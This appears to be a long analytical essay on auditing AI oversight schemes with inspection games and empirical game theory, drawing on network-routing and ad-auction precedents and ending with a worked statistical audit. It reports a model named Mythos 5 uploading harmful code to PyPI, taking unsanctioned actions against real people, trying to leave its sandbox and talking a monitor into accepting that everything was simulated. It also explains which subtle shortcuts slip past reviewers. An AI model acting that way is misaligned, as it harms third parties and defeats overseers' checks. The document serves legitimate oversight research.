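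In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to PyPI, a public library of Python packages. In its written reasoning, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model that were not doing the task, those copies judged 79% to be from real systems.

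Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When stronger signs of realism appeared just before the model committed to the upload, it said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays. Asking an agent whether it thinks a simulation is real is therefore a poor test of whether the simulator produces realistic behaviour.

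In another of these experiments, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder of the task's permitted scope, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An overseer usually states the check rate once, at the start of a task that may run for hundreds of turns. If that statement becomes less effective over time, as the scope reminder did, short rollouts will make it look like a better deterrent than it is.

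Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the problem. Many training environments are simulated, so models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

A separate case arose in UK AISI tests that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for regarding its targets as simulated, and it frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, but to a lesser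 extent.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. In an empirical game, this means keeping those rollouts in the average. Deleting them as artefacts would bias the estimate towards compliance, and the bias would be largest for the agents that most readily call a situation fake.

Rates from such replications are still hard to apply to deployment. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, it had correctly described either the infrastructure or the people as fake. The program that ran the scenario also tried to provoke misconduct.

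### Tests built from real usage

One way to remove artificial cues is to start from real user messages. Williams and colleagues take de-identified conversations from a recent deployment, keep the beginning of each fixed, and have a new model continue from there. The mix of requests is then close to what the model will receive in deployment, which is hard to achieve with invented scenarios.

Recent production data is private, so outside auditors need a substitute. OpenAI tested one by taking about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and having five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, rewrite the final response. A model-based judge graded the responses for 19 categories of misconduct, and the researchers compared the rates with their best estimates for production. They had reason to expect a mismatch because people use these systems differently than they did a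 few years ago. Such comparisons directly measure simulation bias in each category, but only a developer has the production figures needed to make them.

Replay probably predicts common failures in conversation fairly well, but it predicts the payoffs of an oversight game much less well. A recorded conversation contains the user's reaction to the old model. If the new model does something the old one never did, the log doesn't show whether the user would have noticed, objected or approved. The overseer's reaction determines the payoff of a shortcut, so replay can't measure that payoff reliably. For an agent, the simulator also has to invent the results of every new command. Hsu and Arnesen found their gap across six models in agents of this sort, which is a reason to keep comparing test results with production after release.

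### Human overseers

People are worse at finding faults when faults are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

If the same figures applied to reviewing an agent's work, which is a different task, the agent's margin at a 20% check rate would be 10 × 0.2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86 with common shortcuts and 0.40 with rare ones. At a 12% check rate, it would be +0.12 with common shortcuts and −0.16 with rare ones. An analyst who measured reviewers' accuracy on a sample with faults planted in half the items would conclude that a 12% check rate was enough. In deployment, that rate would deter shortcuts until they became rare, and reviewers would then miss too many of them.

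The paid testers who approved a coding agent's commands did far worse than the volunteers. Their detection rate was 17% early on, and at that rate the overseer in the inspection game would have to check at least 59% of tasks to deter shortcuts. The rate later fell to 5%, at which even checking every task would not deter shortcuts.

Those figures don't show how many commands the testers approved without reading, because the log entry is the same when someone reads a command and misjudges it. Fewer prompts might help people who don't read the commands, while a clearer explanation might help those who misjudge them. Recording how long each prompt stays open and whether the user expands the command would help distinguish the two cases.

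Human choices about when to check also depart from equilibrium. Matching pennies has the same cyclical structure as the inspection game. In a matching pennies experiment published in 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt raised one of a player's payoffs from 80 to 320. In equilibrium that player should still choose each option half the time, because the equilibrium mix depends only on the opponent's payoffs, but 96% chose the option with the raised payoff.

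By the same logic, an overseer who stands to lose 200 from a missed shortcut instead of 50 should still check 10% of tasks in equilibrium. A real overseer would probably check more, at least at first. In a milder example, the inspection-game experiment on fines by Nosenzo and colleagues also tested bonuses for compliance. In theory, these bonuses make compliance rarer, but their effect was much weaker than predicted. An equilibrium strategy is therefore a poor model of a human overseer, and an analyst who uses one may err in either direction.

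### Language models in the overseer's role

Running thousands of rollouts with human overseers would be slow and expensive, so a language model often plays the overseer instead. In the Oversight Game, the model that played the human oversaw 99.8% of risky states after training, far more than the paid testers ever did.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026) gives a broader view of how language models behave when they supervise others. In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.32 to its owner. In most of the experiments, one agent is the manager, who sees every contribution and can spend tokens to punish or reward. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

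Adding a manager changed behaviour a great deal, but more in some models than in others. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but it continued to break promises. The measure is lenient, since it counts a contribution of even one token as cooperation.

The manager's model also mattered. Groups did best under Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly as well under Grok 3, which had been a poor contributor. GPT-4o was an almost perfect contributor but was not among the strongest elected managers. An analyst therefore can't choose a simulated overseer by how well the model behaves as a contributor. When the manager's job carried a salary, three models that had never offered private deals began to do so, and Qwen's deals rose from 12 to 26 per 100 agent-rounds. Analysts evidently need to specify the simulated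 overseer's payoffs as carefully as the agent's.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about human oversight. Each setup had only five trials, and with neither a manager nor communication, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation was 96% in one set of runs and 55.5% in another. More importantly, the managers saw every contribution without effort or error, so the game leaves out inattention, the main problem when people supervise agents.

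A program of a few lines could simulate the paid testers better than any language model. It would block each planted fault with a probability that starts at 17% and falls to 5%. A language model could still write the overseer's questions and instructions, while the program draws approvals from measured human rates. But the program can't react to anything new, such as an agent that learns to phrase dangerous commands reassuringly.

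If the deployed overseer is itself a language model, the simulator can use the real one, but its detection rate will still depend on the agent. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the cybersecurity incidents. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those of an internal research model. Another monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, actions and results. The agent's claim that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor. An analyst therefore has to measure each monitor against each agent and give each pairing its own cell in the matrix.

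### The choice of simulator

The way a simulator generates decisions can determine the result, even when the environment is held fixed. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz et al., AAMAS 2026) simulates farming and fishing in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. Nine households along the river decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Water taken upstream does not reach the farms downstream or the lake where the fish breed.

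All the simulators shared the same river, crops and fish and ran for 100 years. Only the farmers' decisions came from different sources:

- In the *procedural* model, farmers followed fixed rules based on past yields and expected water.
- In the *generative* model, a language model played each farmer.
- In the *naive* game model, a language model defined the game between neighbours and then chose the moves.
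- In the *expert-guided* model, the researchers wrote the payoffs, and the program Gambit computed equilibria.

The final column of numbers below is the wealth of the richest household after 100 years. The language model in the first two rows is DeepSeek-R1 with an instruction to maximise its own gain:

| Simulator | Poorest household | Richest household |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | −7,133 | 2,850 |
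| Naive game model | −3,874 | 2,814 |
| Expert-guided, no tax | −246 | 3,310 |
| Expert-guided, with a tax on water use | 4,042 | 4,620 |

The first three rows describe the same self-interested farmers without a tax. Their predictions for the poorest household differ by as much as 6,887, so at least one must be off by at least half of that, about 3,440. An analyst can calculate this lower bound on bias without deployment data. Agreement would be less informative, because simulators can share a mistake, and all of these relied on the same model of the river.

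Part of the disagreement arose because the language models reduced irrigation to a choice between "high" and "low" and never treated zero fields as a low number, even when a household was deep in debt. The equivalent in an oversight audit would be a simulator that leaves out the option of doing nothing.

Replacing the language model also changed the outcome. In the naive game model, when farmers had a "balanced" personality, the poorest household ended at −278 with gpt-oss-20b and at −3,874 with QwQ-32B. Shi and colleagues write that the poorest household always did better with altruistic or balanced farmers than with selfish ones, apart from one case in which QwQ-32B made identical choices. Their figures contain other exceptions. For example, with gpt-oss-20b in the naive game model, the poorest household ended at −3,122 with altruistic farmers and at −895 with selfish ones.

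The study also concludes that changing the payoffs shapes behaviour more effectively than instructions in a prompt. Its expert-guided model was almost bound to produce this result, because Gambit computes the optimal moves for whatever payoffs it receives. The result doesn't show that a farmer or a language model would respond to the tax. An auditor who uses a solver to play the agent likewise assumes that the agent responds to its payoffs, which is often the claim being tested. The study can't identify the most accurate simulator, because it compares simulators with one another and not with the choices of real farmers.

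### Model updates

An estimate applies to the versions of the models that produced it. If a new version behaves differently, the old payoff matrix is wrong, whether the behavior improved or worsened. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the shortcut rate in peralice's honeypot fell from 57% to 34%, and a notice that had no effect on Fable 5.1 changed Fable 5.2's behavior. In Anthropic's reconstructed cybersecurity exercise, severely harmful actions fell from 82% of runs with Mythos 5 to 33% with Mythos 5.1. In a set of coding tasks, attempts to leave the sandbox fell from 59% to zero.

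Updates can also make a model behave worse without an obvious warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included several training environments designed to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it, and now thinks leaving out the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct.

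The overseer's ability to catch misbehavior also changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A detection rate measured on last year's agent may therefore be too high for this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

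If every row of a payoff matrix uses the same model under different prompts, updating that model makes the whole matrix out of date. When the overseer has committed to one checking rule, the analyst can rerun only the profiles that contain that rule. Small changes take many more runs to detect than large ones. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, telling a rate of 82% from one of 33% takes about 15 runs of each version, while telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140. In the inspection game, a change from 2% to 4% would double the overseer's loss from unchecked shortcuts.

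## Audits of claimed incentives in networks and markets

The 2025 survey by Wellman and colleagues lists applications of empirical game-theoretic analysis from poker and financial regulation to the removal of space debris, but no audit of an AI oversight scheme. The nearest precedents concern computer networks, trading tournaments and advertising auctions. In each, researchers tested whether rules created the incentives claimed for them.

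### Introduction-based routing

On most networks, a computer can send messages to strangers, which makes attacks easy. Under *introduction-based routing*, a computer (or *node*) must open a connection before it sends anything, and it can open one only through introductions by nodes that already have connections. Every node keeps its own reputation scores for others, adjusts them after reports of attacks, and passes those reports on. It uses the scores to decide which connections to make, accept or close.

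Earlier simulations had shown that such a network resists attacks well if every honest node follows the protocol. Wellman, Kim and Duong asked whether honest nodes would choose to follow it. A node that follows the protocol must refuse some connections that might have been valuable, so it might prefer to accept every connection and rely on other nodes to be vigilant.

A strategy in their study was a list of settings, such as the reputation score below which a node refuses a connection. They classed one region of these settings as compliant and the rest as non-compliant, then repeated four steps:

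1. Find equilibria among the strategies included so far.
2. Starting from the most compliant equilibrium, search for a non-compliant strategy that some player would gain by adopting.
3. Starting from the least compliant equilibrium, search for a compliant strategy that some player would gain by adopting.
4. Add any strategy that succeeded and begin again, until no search succeeds or time runs out.

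An analyst who expects a protocol to work may look harder for strategies that support it. An analyst who alternates between searching for strategies that support the protocol and strategies that undermine it has to look for evidence against both possible verdicts.

In the simulated networks, a few root nodes connected the internet providers, and each provider served many clients and one server. Attackers picked a target, and 5% of their messages to it were attacks. The target detected 90% of these, and 30% of the rest succeeded, so about 3% of all attacks got through. Other attackers filed false reports to ruin a node's reputation.

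Between May 2012 and May 2013, the researchers ran well over three million simulations of three such networks:

| Network | Profiles simulated | Runs | Equilibria | Compliance by node | Compliance by role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,956 nodes, attacks on servers | 36% | 778,000 | 11 | 1.0–99.3% | 33.9–94.1% |
| 633 nodes, attacks on servers and clients | 2% | 2,566,000 | 13 | 96.8–99.8% | 55.8–98.3% |
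| 2,045 nodes, attacks on servers and clients | 23% | 54,000 | 1 | 96.8% | 25.0% |

For the first two networks, the table counts profiles with a regret of at most 10, which is small compared with payoffs that were generally above 100,000. The last two columns differ because clients make up most of the nodes but only one of the four roles. In one equilibrium of the first network, everyone except the clients complies, so compliance is 75% by role and 2.1% by node.

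In the first network, servers were the only targets of attack, and they played the same compliant strategy in all eleven equilibria. The search had found this strategy automatically, and it did much better than the one the protocol's designers had supplied. Clients, providers and root nodes had only weak reasons to comply or not. In the second network, clients were also targets, and they complied in all thirteen equilibria.

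The third network doesn't fit this pattern, because its servers were targets and still did not comply. Wellman, Kim and Duong regard this as weak evidence against the protocol. They had drawn the boundary of compliance somewhat arbitrarily, and the servers' strategy was close to it. The strategy also earned only 22 more than a compliant alternative, which is less than the regret of 70 that their search allowed in this network.

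They also point out that the result depends on one client strategy that the search added in its last round. Without it, everyone except the providers would comply in the only equilibrium. This third argument is less convincing, because the strategy belongs to the simulated game and leaving it out would be an omission error. If one late addition could reverse the servers' behaviour, another round might have changed the verdict again.

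Full compliance was never an equilibrium. Wellman, Kim and Duong suggest that once enough nodes comply, the network is safe enough for the others to stop, much as the overseer in the inspection game has no reason to check an agent that always complies. They conclude that the protocol creates an incentive for substantial but not universal compliance, which is enough for its security aims, and that providers and root nodes need further incentives.

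The evidence for the first part of this judgement is good, at least for clients under attack. The second part is harder to assess because the published results include the level of compliance in each equilibrium but not the number of successful attacks.

The researchers used hierarchical reduction to make the first network manageable, so a single player controlled all 49 servers. The simulations therefore tested only whether the servers would gain by abandoning the protocol together. They couldn't have detected whether one server would gain by leaving the work to the other 48. The second network had two server players with nine servers each, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

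### Which equilibrium the verdict refers to

Compliance in the first network would still vary widely under a stricter tolerance. Two of the eleven equilibria had an estimated regret of 0.0 to one decimal place. In one of them 1.4% of nodes comply, and in the other 54.9%.

The verdict therefore depends on what the designers claim. If they claim that the network *can* settle into a state where nearly all nodes comply, the results support them, since one near-equilibrium has 99.3% compliance. If they claim that most nodes will comply wherever the network settles, the equilibrium with 1.4% compliance is a counterexample. If they claim that nodes *will* reach a compliant state, the list of equilibria isn't enough to test the claim, because the outcome also depends on how nodes behave at the start and how they adjust.

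The scenario from the Oversight Game in which an agent lets party guests into a user's home shows how much starting behavior can affect the outcome. Asking benefits the AI only if the human oversees more than one time in nine, and overseeing benefits the human only if the AI asks more often than that. If the AI starts by asking 5% of the time, the human starts by overseeing 5% of the time, and both gradually move towards whichever action has the higher payoff, the AI ends up never asking and the human never overseeing. If both start at 20%, the AI ends up always asking and the human always overseeing. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a designer could fix the first without changing them, for example by requiring oversight of every task for the first month.

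An auditor who knows the starting point can simulate the adjustment. Otherwise, it is safest to report every equilibrium found and judge the scheme by the worst. Even that judgment can be too favorable, because the search may have missed a worse equilibrium. Wellman, Kim and Duong searched with replicator dynamics, which can miss equilibria, so the high compliance in the second network holds for the thirteen they found but may not hold for others.

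### A penalty that could not work

In the Trading Agent Competition, research groups entered programs that traded against one another. One game simulated 220 days of a supply chain in which the programs bought components, assembled computers and sold them. During the 2003 tournament, entrants noticed that ordering huge quantities of components on the first day was profitable. The organisers changed several rules to discourage this, but the changes weren't enough.

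Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, examined whether a higher storage charge would have stopped the excess buying. According to the survey, they estimated a separate empirical game for each of several charges and compared how much the programs bought in equilibrium. Higher charges reduced the buying, but no charge within the range they considered reasonable would have eliminated the excess.

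Analysts need to solve the game again at each setting because players adapt to a new rule. Suppose the penalty in the inspection game rises from 9 to 19. In the new equilibrium, the overseer checks only 5% of tasks, down from 10%, and the agent takes as many shortcuts as before. An analyst who kept the check rate at 10% would see the agent's margin for complying rise from 0 to 1.0 and wrongly conclude that the higher penalty deters shortcuts.

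This negative result is useful because it showed the organisers that the fault lay in the design, not the size of the charge, so adjusting the charge further would have been wasted effort. Simulation error is also a smaller worry than usual, because the tournament itself ran on a simulator. The model matched the entrants' actual behaviour, which few studies of this type can check. But Vorobeychik and colleagues built the model after seeing that behaviour, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

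### Testing an auction from the buyer's side

When someone opens a web page, an exchange often auctions the advertising space on it. Until recently, most exchanges used *second-price auctions*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The claimed incentive is that buyers do best by bidding what the space is worth to them. If the space is worth 6 to a buyer and the highest rival bid is 4, any bid above 4 wins at a price of 4, so bidding less than 6 gains the buyer nothing and risks losing the space.

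But the exchange's software is secret, and the seller could break these rules. It might charge a price closer to the winner's own bid, or use a buyer's past bids to set a higher *reserve price*, the minimum at which it will sell. An auction is *incentive compatible* if bidding truthfully really is a buyer's best strategy.

Purchase records can give grounds for suspicion. The advertising company NextRoll (2018) examined its purchases on several exchanges and found that one often charged it about 90% of its bid. In a second-price auction the price comes from a rival's bid, so it shouldn't follow the buyer's own bid so closely. A reserve price based on NextRoll's earlier bids could produce this pattern, but the records alone aren't enough to establish what rule the exchange used. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*,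 cite the US Department of Justice's 2023 allegations of non-truthful behaviour only to motivate their own mathematical work.

A buyer can learn more by changing her bids on purpose. Deng and Lahaie published a test of this kind in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019), and Deng (2020), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, gives a full account of it. The buyer multiplies each bid at random by 1 − α, 1 or 1 + α, where α is a small fraction such as 5%. Let û(b) be her average profit from bidding b, calculated as if b were her true value. In a truthful auction, û rises with b at a rate equal to the probability of winning, and that probability never falls as the bid rises. For a buyer with true value v, it follows that

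[û(v) − û((1 − α)v)] / α ≤ v × (probability of winning with v) ≤ [û((1 + α)v) − û(v)] / α.

Suppose the space is worth 6 and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A bidder who bids b wins with probability b/10 and pays b/2 on average when they win, so û(b) = b²/20. With α = 10%, the three parts of the inequality are 3.42, 3.6 and 3.78, so it holds, as it should in a truthful auction. If winners paid their own bids instead, û would be zero for every bid. The auction would then fail the test, because the right-hand side would be 0, well below 3.6.

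If the exchange charged the winner's own bid in a fraction κ of auctions, the right-hand side would be 3.78 × (1 − κ). This drops below 3.6 only when κ exceeds about 5%, so the audit would miss a smaller deception. A smaller α tightens the bounds but makes the differences in profit harder to measure, and the standard error grows in proportion to 1/α.

Deng tried the test on more than 20 million auction records from Google's exchange, covering one large advertiser over a week. The bids were real, but Deng simulated the auction rules to know the right answer. The results therefore show how well the test works, but not whether Google's own auctions were truthful. With κ at 40% or more, the test detected the violation at every level of α. With κ at 20%, it missed the violation only when α was 1%. It never rejected the true second-price auction.

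The inequality averages over all the auctions in a day. A clear violation refutes the claim, but an auction could satisfy the inequality and still reward dishonest bids for some kinds of advertising space.

### Bids that affect later auctions

An exchange can run a truthful auction every time and still penalize high bids by raising the buyer's reserve price in later auctions. Lahaie and colleagues developed tests for this in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) and found that several natural ways of running the experiments don't work.

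A buyer who raises her bids to test whether a seller uses them against her can be misled if she adds a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose half of her bids are 1 and half are 3. A seller who sets a reserve price from these bids alone does best with a reserve of 3, which earns 1.5 per auction on average, compared with 1 for a reserve of 1. If the buyer adds 1.5 to every bid, the bids become 2.5 and 4.5. The best reserve falls to 2.5, which earns 2.5 per auction, compared with an average of 2.25 for a reserve of 4.5. Because the reserve fell when she bid more, the buyer might wrongly conclude that the seller doesn't use her bids against her. Multiplying every bid by 1.5 avoids this problem because it also multiplies the best reserve by 1.5.

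Another mistake is to vary bids at random from one auction to the next. If the seller calculates one reserve price per website, raised and lowered bids on the same website will face the same reserve, so comparing them will show no difference. The buyer has to raise all her bids on some websites and lower them all on others, so she has to know or guess how the seller divides the market.

In the test that Deng describes, the buyer raises her bids in some groups of auctions and lowers them in others for one day, then bids truthfully. For each group, she multiplies the change in her bids by her later average profit, then averages the results across groups. If she bid 20% more in one group and later earned 0.9 per auction, and bid 20% less in another and later earned 1.1, the statistic is (0.2 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.1) / 2 = −0.02. Over many groups, a negative value suggests that higher bids lead to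 higher reserve prices, while a positive value suggests that the exchange gives low bidders fewer chances to bid.

On the same records, changes of 20% or 30% revealed simulated reserve prices based on past bids in every case except the auction in which winners always pay their own bids. A truthful buyer earns nothing in that auction whatever the reserve, so the statistic was zero. A real buyer would bid less than her value and would care a great deal about the reserve. The other test would already have shown that this auction is untruthful, which is a good reason to run both.

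Slow-acting rules are harder to detect. Deng also simulated an exchange whose terms on the final day depended on the buyer's results over the preceding days. Detecting this took changes of 20% on the first day when the exchange looked back two days, and 40% when it looked back four. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues warn in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* that any further business constraints on the reserve price also limit the buyer's ability to see the effect of her own bids.

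### The size of a violation

These tests answer yes or no, but a buyer will also want to know how far an auction is from being truthful. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) introduces an index for this purpose:

[û((1 + α)v) − û((1 − α)v)] / [2α × v × (probability of winning with v)], averaged over the buyer's values, for a very small α.

In the example above, the index is (2.178 − 1.458) / (0.2 × 3.6) = 1, as it is for any truthful auction. An auction in which winners pay their own bids scores 0, and a mixture of the two scores the fraction that is truthful. On Google's data, adding revenue-maximising reserve prices based on past bids to a second-price auction lowered the index from 1.0 to 0.8, the same drop as making winners pay their own bids in a fifth of auctions.

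The index depends only on small changes to the bid, so it might not reflect a larger change that would be profitable for the buyer. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) instead measures regret, which empirical games also use. The buyer enters different bids in different auctions and estimates how much more she could earn than by bidding truthfully. The paper considers, among other practices, a reserve price set at half of the highest bid in the same auction. Suppose the ad space is worth 10 to a buyer and the highest rival bid is 2. If she bids 10 truthfully, the reserve is 5, so she pays 5. If she bids 4, she still wins but pays only 2, so her regret from bidding truthfully is 3.

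Testing bids cannot realistically prove that an auction is always truthful. Milionis and Pires study a tester who can submit any combination of bids and see the result. They use a theorem by Roger Myerson, which implies that raising a bid in a truthful auction never reduces what the buyer wins. If n buyers each have two possible bids, finding a single violation of this rule can require testing on the order of 2ⁿ combinations of bids, or about a billion for 30 buyers.

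It is far easier to distinguish a truthful auction from one that would become truthful only if its results changed for at least a fraction ε of all bid combinations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes roughly n/ε queries for n buyers, or about 3,000 for 30 buyers and ε = 1%. But ε counts every combination equally, so an auction could pass and still give buyers a strong incentive to lie if the violations are rare and very profitable, or if they affect exactly the bids that buyers usually make. The tester also controls everyone's bids, which a real buyer cannot do.

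### Simulated and live tests

In the routing and supply-chain studies, researchers had full access to a simulator, so they could give any player any strategy and test rules that nobody had adopted. The main burden was computing time. One run of the largest routing network took about ten minutes, so its 778,000 runs would have taken a single processor nearly 15 years. But these runs could not have shown whether an internet provider had actually installed software that departed from the protocol.

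A live test uses the real rules, including any that the seller has concealed, and so can detect design error directly. It costs the buyer the profit she loses by distorting her bids. In Deng's data, the test for effects on later auctions reduced the buyer's profit on the day of the changes by about 1% when bids varied by up to 10%, and by nearly 13% when they varied by up to 40%. Because a live test changes only one player's behaviour, it can show that truthful bidding isn't best for this buyer against her present rivals, but not what would happen if they all adapted or if the exchange switched to a different rule.

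For an AI agent, the closest equivalent would be to plant harmless shortcuts in its real work and record how often the overseer finds them and what then happens to the agent. As with reserve prices, if overseers check a project more often after finding a shortcut in it, the tester has to plant many shortcuts in some projects and none in others, because spreading them evenly would hide that effect.

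Both kinds of test measure which actions would benefit players, but players may not choose those actions. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson) reviews experiments on whether people report truthfully under mechanisms designed to make truthful reporting their best choice. An agent can likewise take shortcuts even when the rules reward compliance more, so an auditor who has confirmed the payoffs still has to observe the agent.

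## A worked audit of an oversight scheme

Suppose a company claims that complying is its coding agent's best choice when the overseer checks 20% of the agent's actions. The audit below tests this claim. The numbers are illustrative, and the payoffs come from the inspection game. The agent gets 0 for complying, 1 for a shortcut the overseer misses, and −9 for a shortcut the overseer catches.

### Making the claim testable

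The claim is literally conditional, so it could be true even if the company checked nothing. Customers will take it to mean that the company also checks 20% of actions, so the audit has to test both the conditional claim and the checking rate.

The catch rate also depends on how many actions a shortcut takes. If a check finds 60% of the shortcuts it looks at and each shortcut is a single action, the overseer catches 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of them. If a shortcut takes three actions, and the overseer has an independent chance of catching it at each one, the overseer catches 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%, which is a much stronger deterrent. In this audit, a shortcut is one action, and each rollout contains one opportunity to take it.

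Before starting, the auditor should also write down the payoff measure, the alternatives to complying, the acceptable error rates and the number of runs. An auditor who chooses these after seeing the results can usually get the verdict they want.

### The margin and the number of runs

Let q be the probability that the overseer catches a shortcut. As before, a shortcut earns 1 − 10q on average, so the incentive margin is 10q − 1 and the claim holds if q is above 10%.

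A single shortcut has two possible payoffs, 10 apart, so the standard deviation of its payoff is 10 × √(q(1 − q)). If every check finds the shortcut, then q is 20%, the margin is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 4.

To certify the claim with a one-sided 5% test, the estimated margin has to be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. An agent with a true margin of zero would pass this test only 5% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, an agent needs a true margin a further 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. The standard error of an average of n runs is the standard deviation divided by √n, so

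n = (2.487 × standard deviation / margin)².

With a standard deviation of 4 and a margin of 1.0, this gives 99 runs of the shortcut. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Case | Shortcuts caught | Margin | Standard deviation | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% checked, every shortcut found | 20% | 1.0 | 4.00 | 99 |
| 20% checked, 60% found | 12% | 0.2 | 3.25 | 1,633 |
| 15% checked, 60% found | 9% | −0.10 | 2.86 | about 5,060 |

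The margin in the middle row is a fifth as large as in the top row, which by itself would multiply the number of runs by 25. The smaller standard deviation reduces that factor to about 16.5.

The bottom row could arise if the software selects 20% of actions but reviewers open only three in four of them. The claim would then be false, and showing that the margin is negative would take 5,060 runs. A simulator with a built-in check rate of 20% would not reveal the shortfall, but the company's own records might. If the true rate is 15%, a random sample of 368 actions from the review log is enough to show that the rate is below 20%, with the same error rates.

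The formula relies on a normal approximation, but there are few enough possible outcomes that the auditor can enumerate them and calculate exact probabilities. In the top row, the auditor certifies the claim if the overseer catches at least 16 of the 99 shortcuts. That would happen 3.7% of the time if the true margin were zero and 86% of the time if it were 1.0, slightly better than planned.

In a real audit, the payoff from complying would also vary between tasks. If its standard deviation were also 4, the auditor would need 198 independent runs of each strategy instead of 99 runs of one. Running both strategies on the same tasks and subtracting the payoffs task by task reduces this to 99 pairs if the two strategies' payoffs have a correlation of 0.5.

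### Refuting the claim and certifying it

Besides always taking the shortcut, the agent might deviate by taking it only late in a session, in files that reviewers seldom open, or when it would be hard to notice. The auditor can leave out strategies that randomise between complying and a deviation already on the list, since they are profitable only if that deviation is.

One profitable deviation refutes the claim. Suppose a check finds 80% of crude shortcuts and 40% of subtle ones, and opportunities are split evenly between the two types. An agent that always takes the shortcut loses 0.2 on average. But an agent that takes only the subtle ones gains 1 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.2 each time, so the claim is false even though the company does check 20% of actions.

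An auditor who tries many deviations will find some that look profitable by chance. With ten independent deviations whose true gain is zero, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of deviations, so the auditor would test each of the ten at 0.5%. The auditor would need about 1,140 runs to show that the subtle shortcut is profitable if it were the only deviation tested, and about 2,150 if it were one of ten. Alternatively, the auditor can use one set of runs to pick the most promising deviation and a fresh set to test it alone at 5%.

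Certification reverses the burden of proof. The auditor has to show that every tested deviation is unprofitable, so the claim passes only if each deviation passes its own test at the 5% level. This procedure, called an *intersection-union test*, needs no correction for the number of deviations. If a deviation on the list is actually profitable, the auditor can certify the claim by mistake only if that deviation passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other deviations to pass as well can only make a mistaken certificate less likely.

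The drawback is a loss of power. If ten deviations each have a margin of 0.2 and an 80% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. To restore an 80% chance overall, each deviation needs about a 98% chance of passing, which takes about 3,530 runs of each, or more than 35,000 in all. Clearly unprofitable deviations reduce power very little, since one with a margin of 1.0 would almost never fail after 1,633 runs.

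Under these rules, a company that wants a certificate benefits from a short list of deviations, while a critic who wants a refutation can try a long list and neglect the correction. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore set the list, or it should at least be published before the runs begin.

Many audits will end without either verdict, and the auditor shouldn't treat a failed refutation as a certificate. Suppose the true margin is −0.10 and an auditor looks for a profitable deviation with only 99 runs. The standard error is about 0.29, almost three times the effect, so the auditor will find nothing about nine times in ten. The auditor could then accurately report finding no incentive to take shortcuts, even though one exists.

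### The four-cell test on the same runs

The auditor can use the same rollouts to test whether the agent and the overseer are playing a potential game. The overseer checks actions at random, so the 1,633 runs in which the agent takes the shortcut split into about 327 with a check and 1,306 without. The auditor also needs some runs in which the agent complies, both with and without a check.

The four-cell test asks whether the two players' interaction contrasts are equal. The easiest way to apply it is to subtract the overseer's payoff from the agent's within each run, average these differences in each cell, and calculate a single contrast from the four averages. The game has a potential only if this contrast is zero. A missed shortcut lowers the overseer's payoff by 50 and a check by 1, so with 60% detection the average differences are:

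| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
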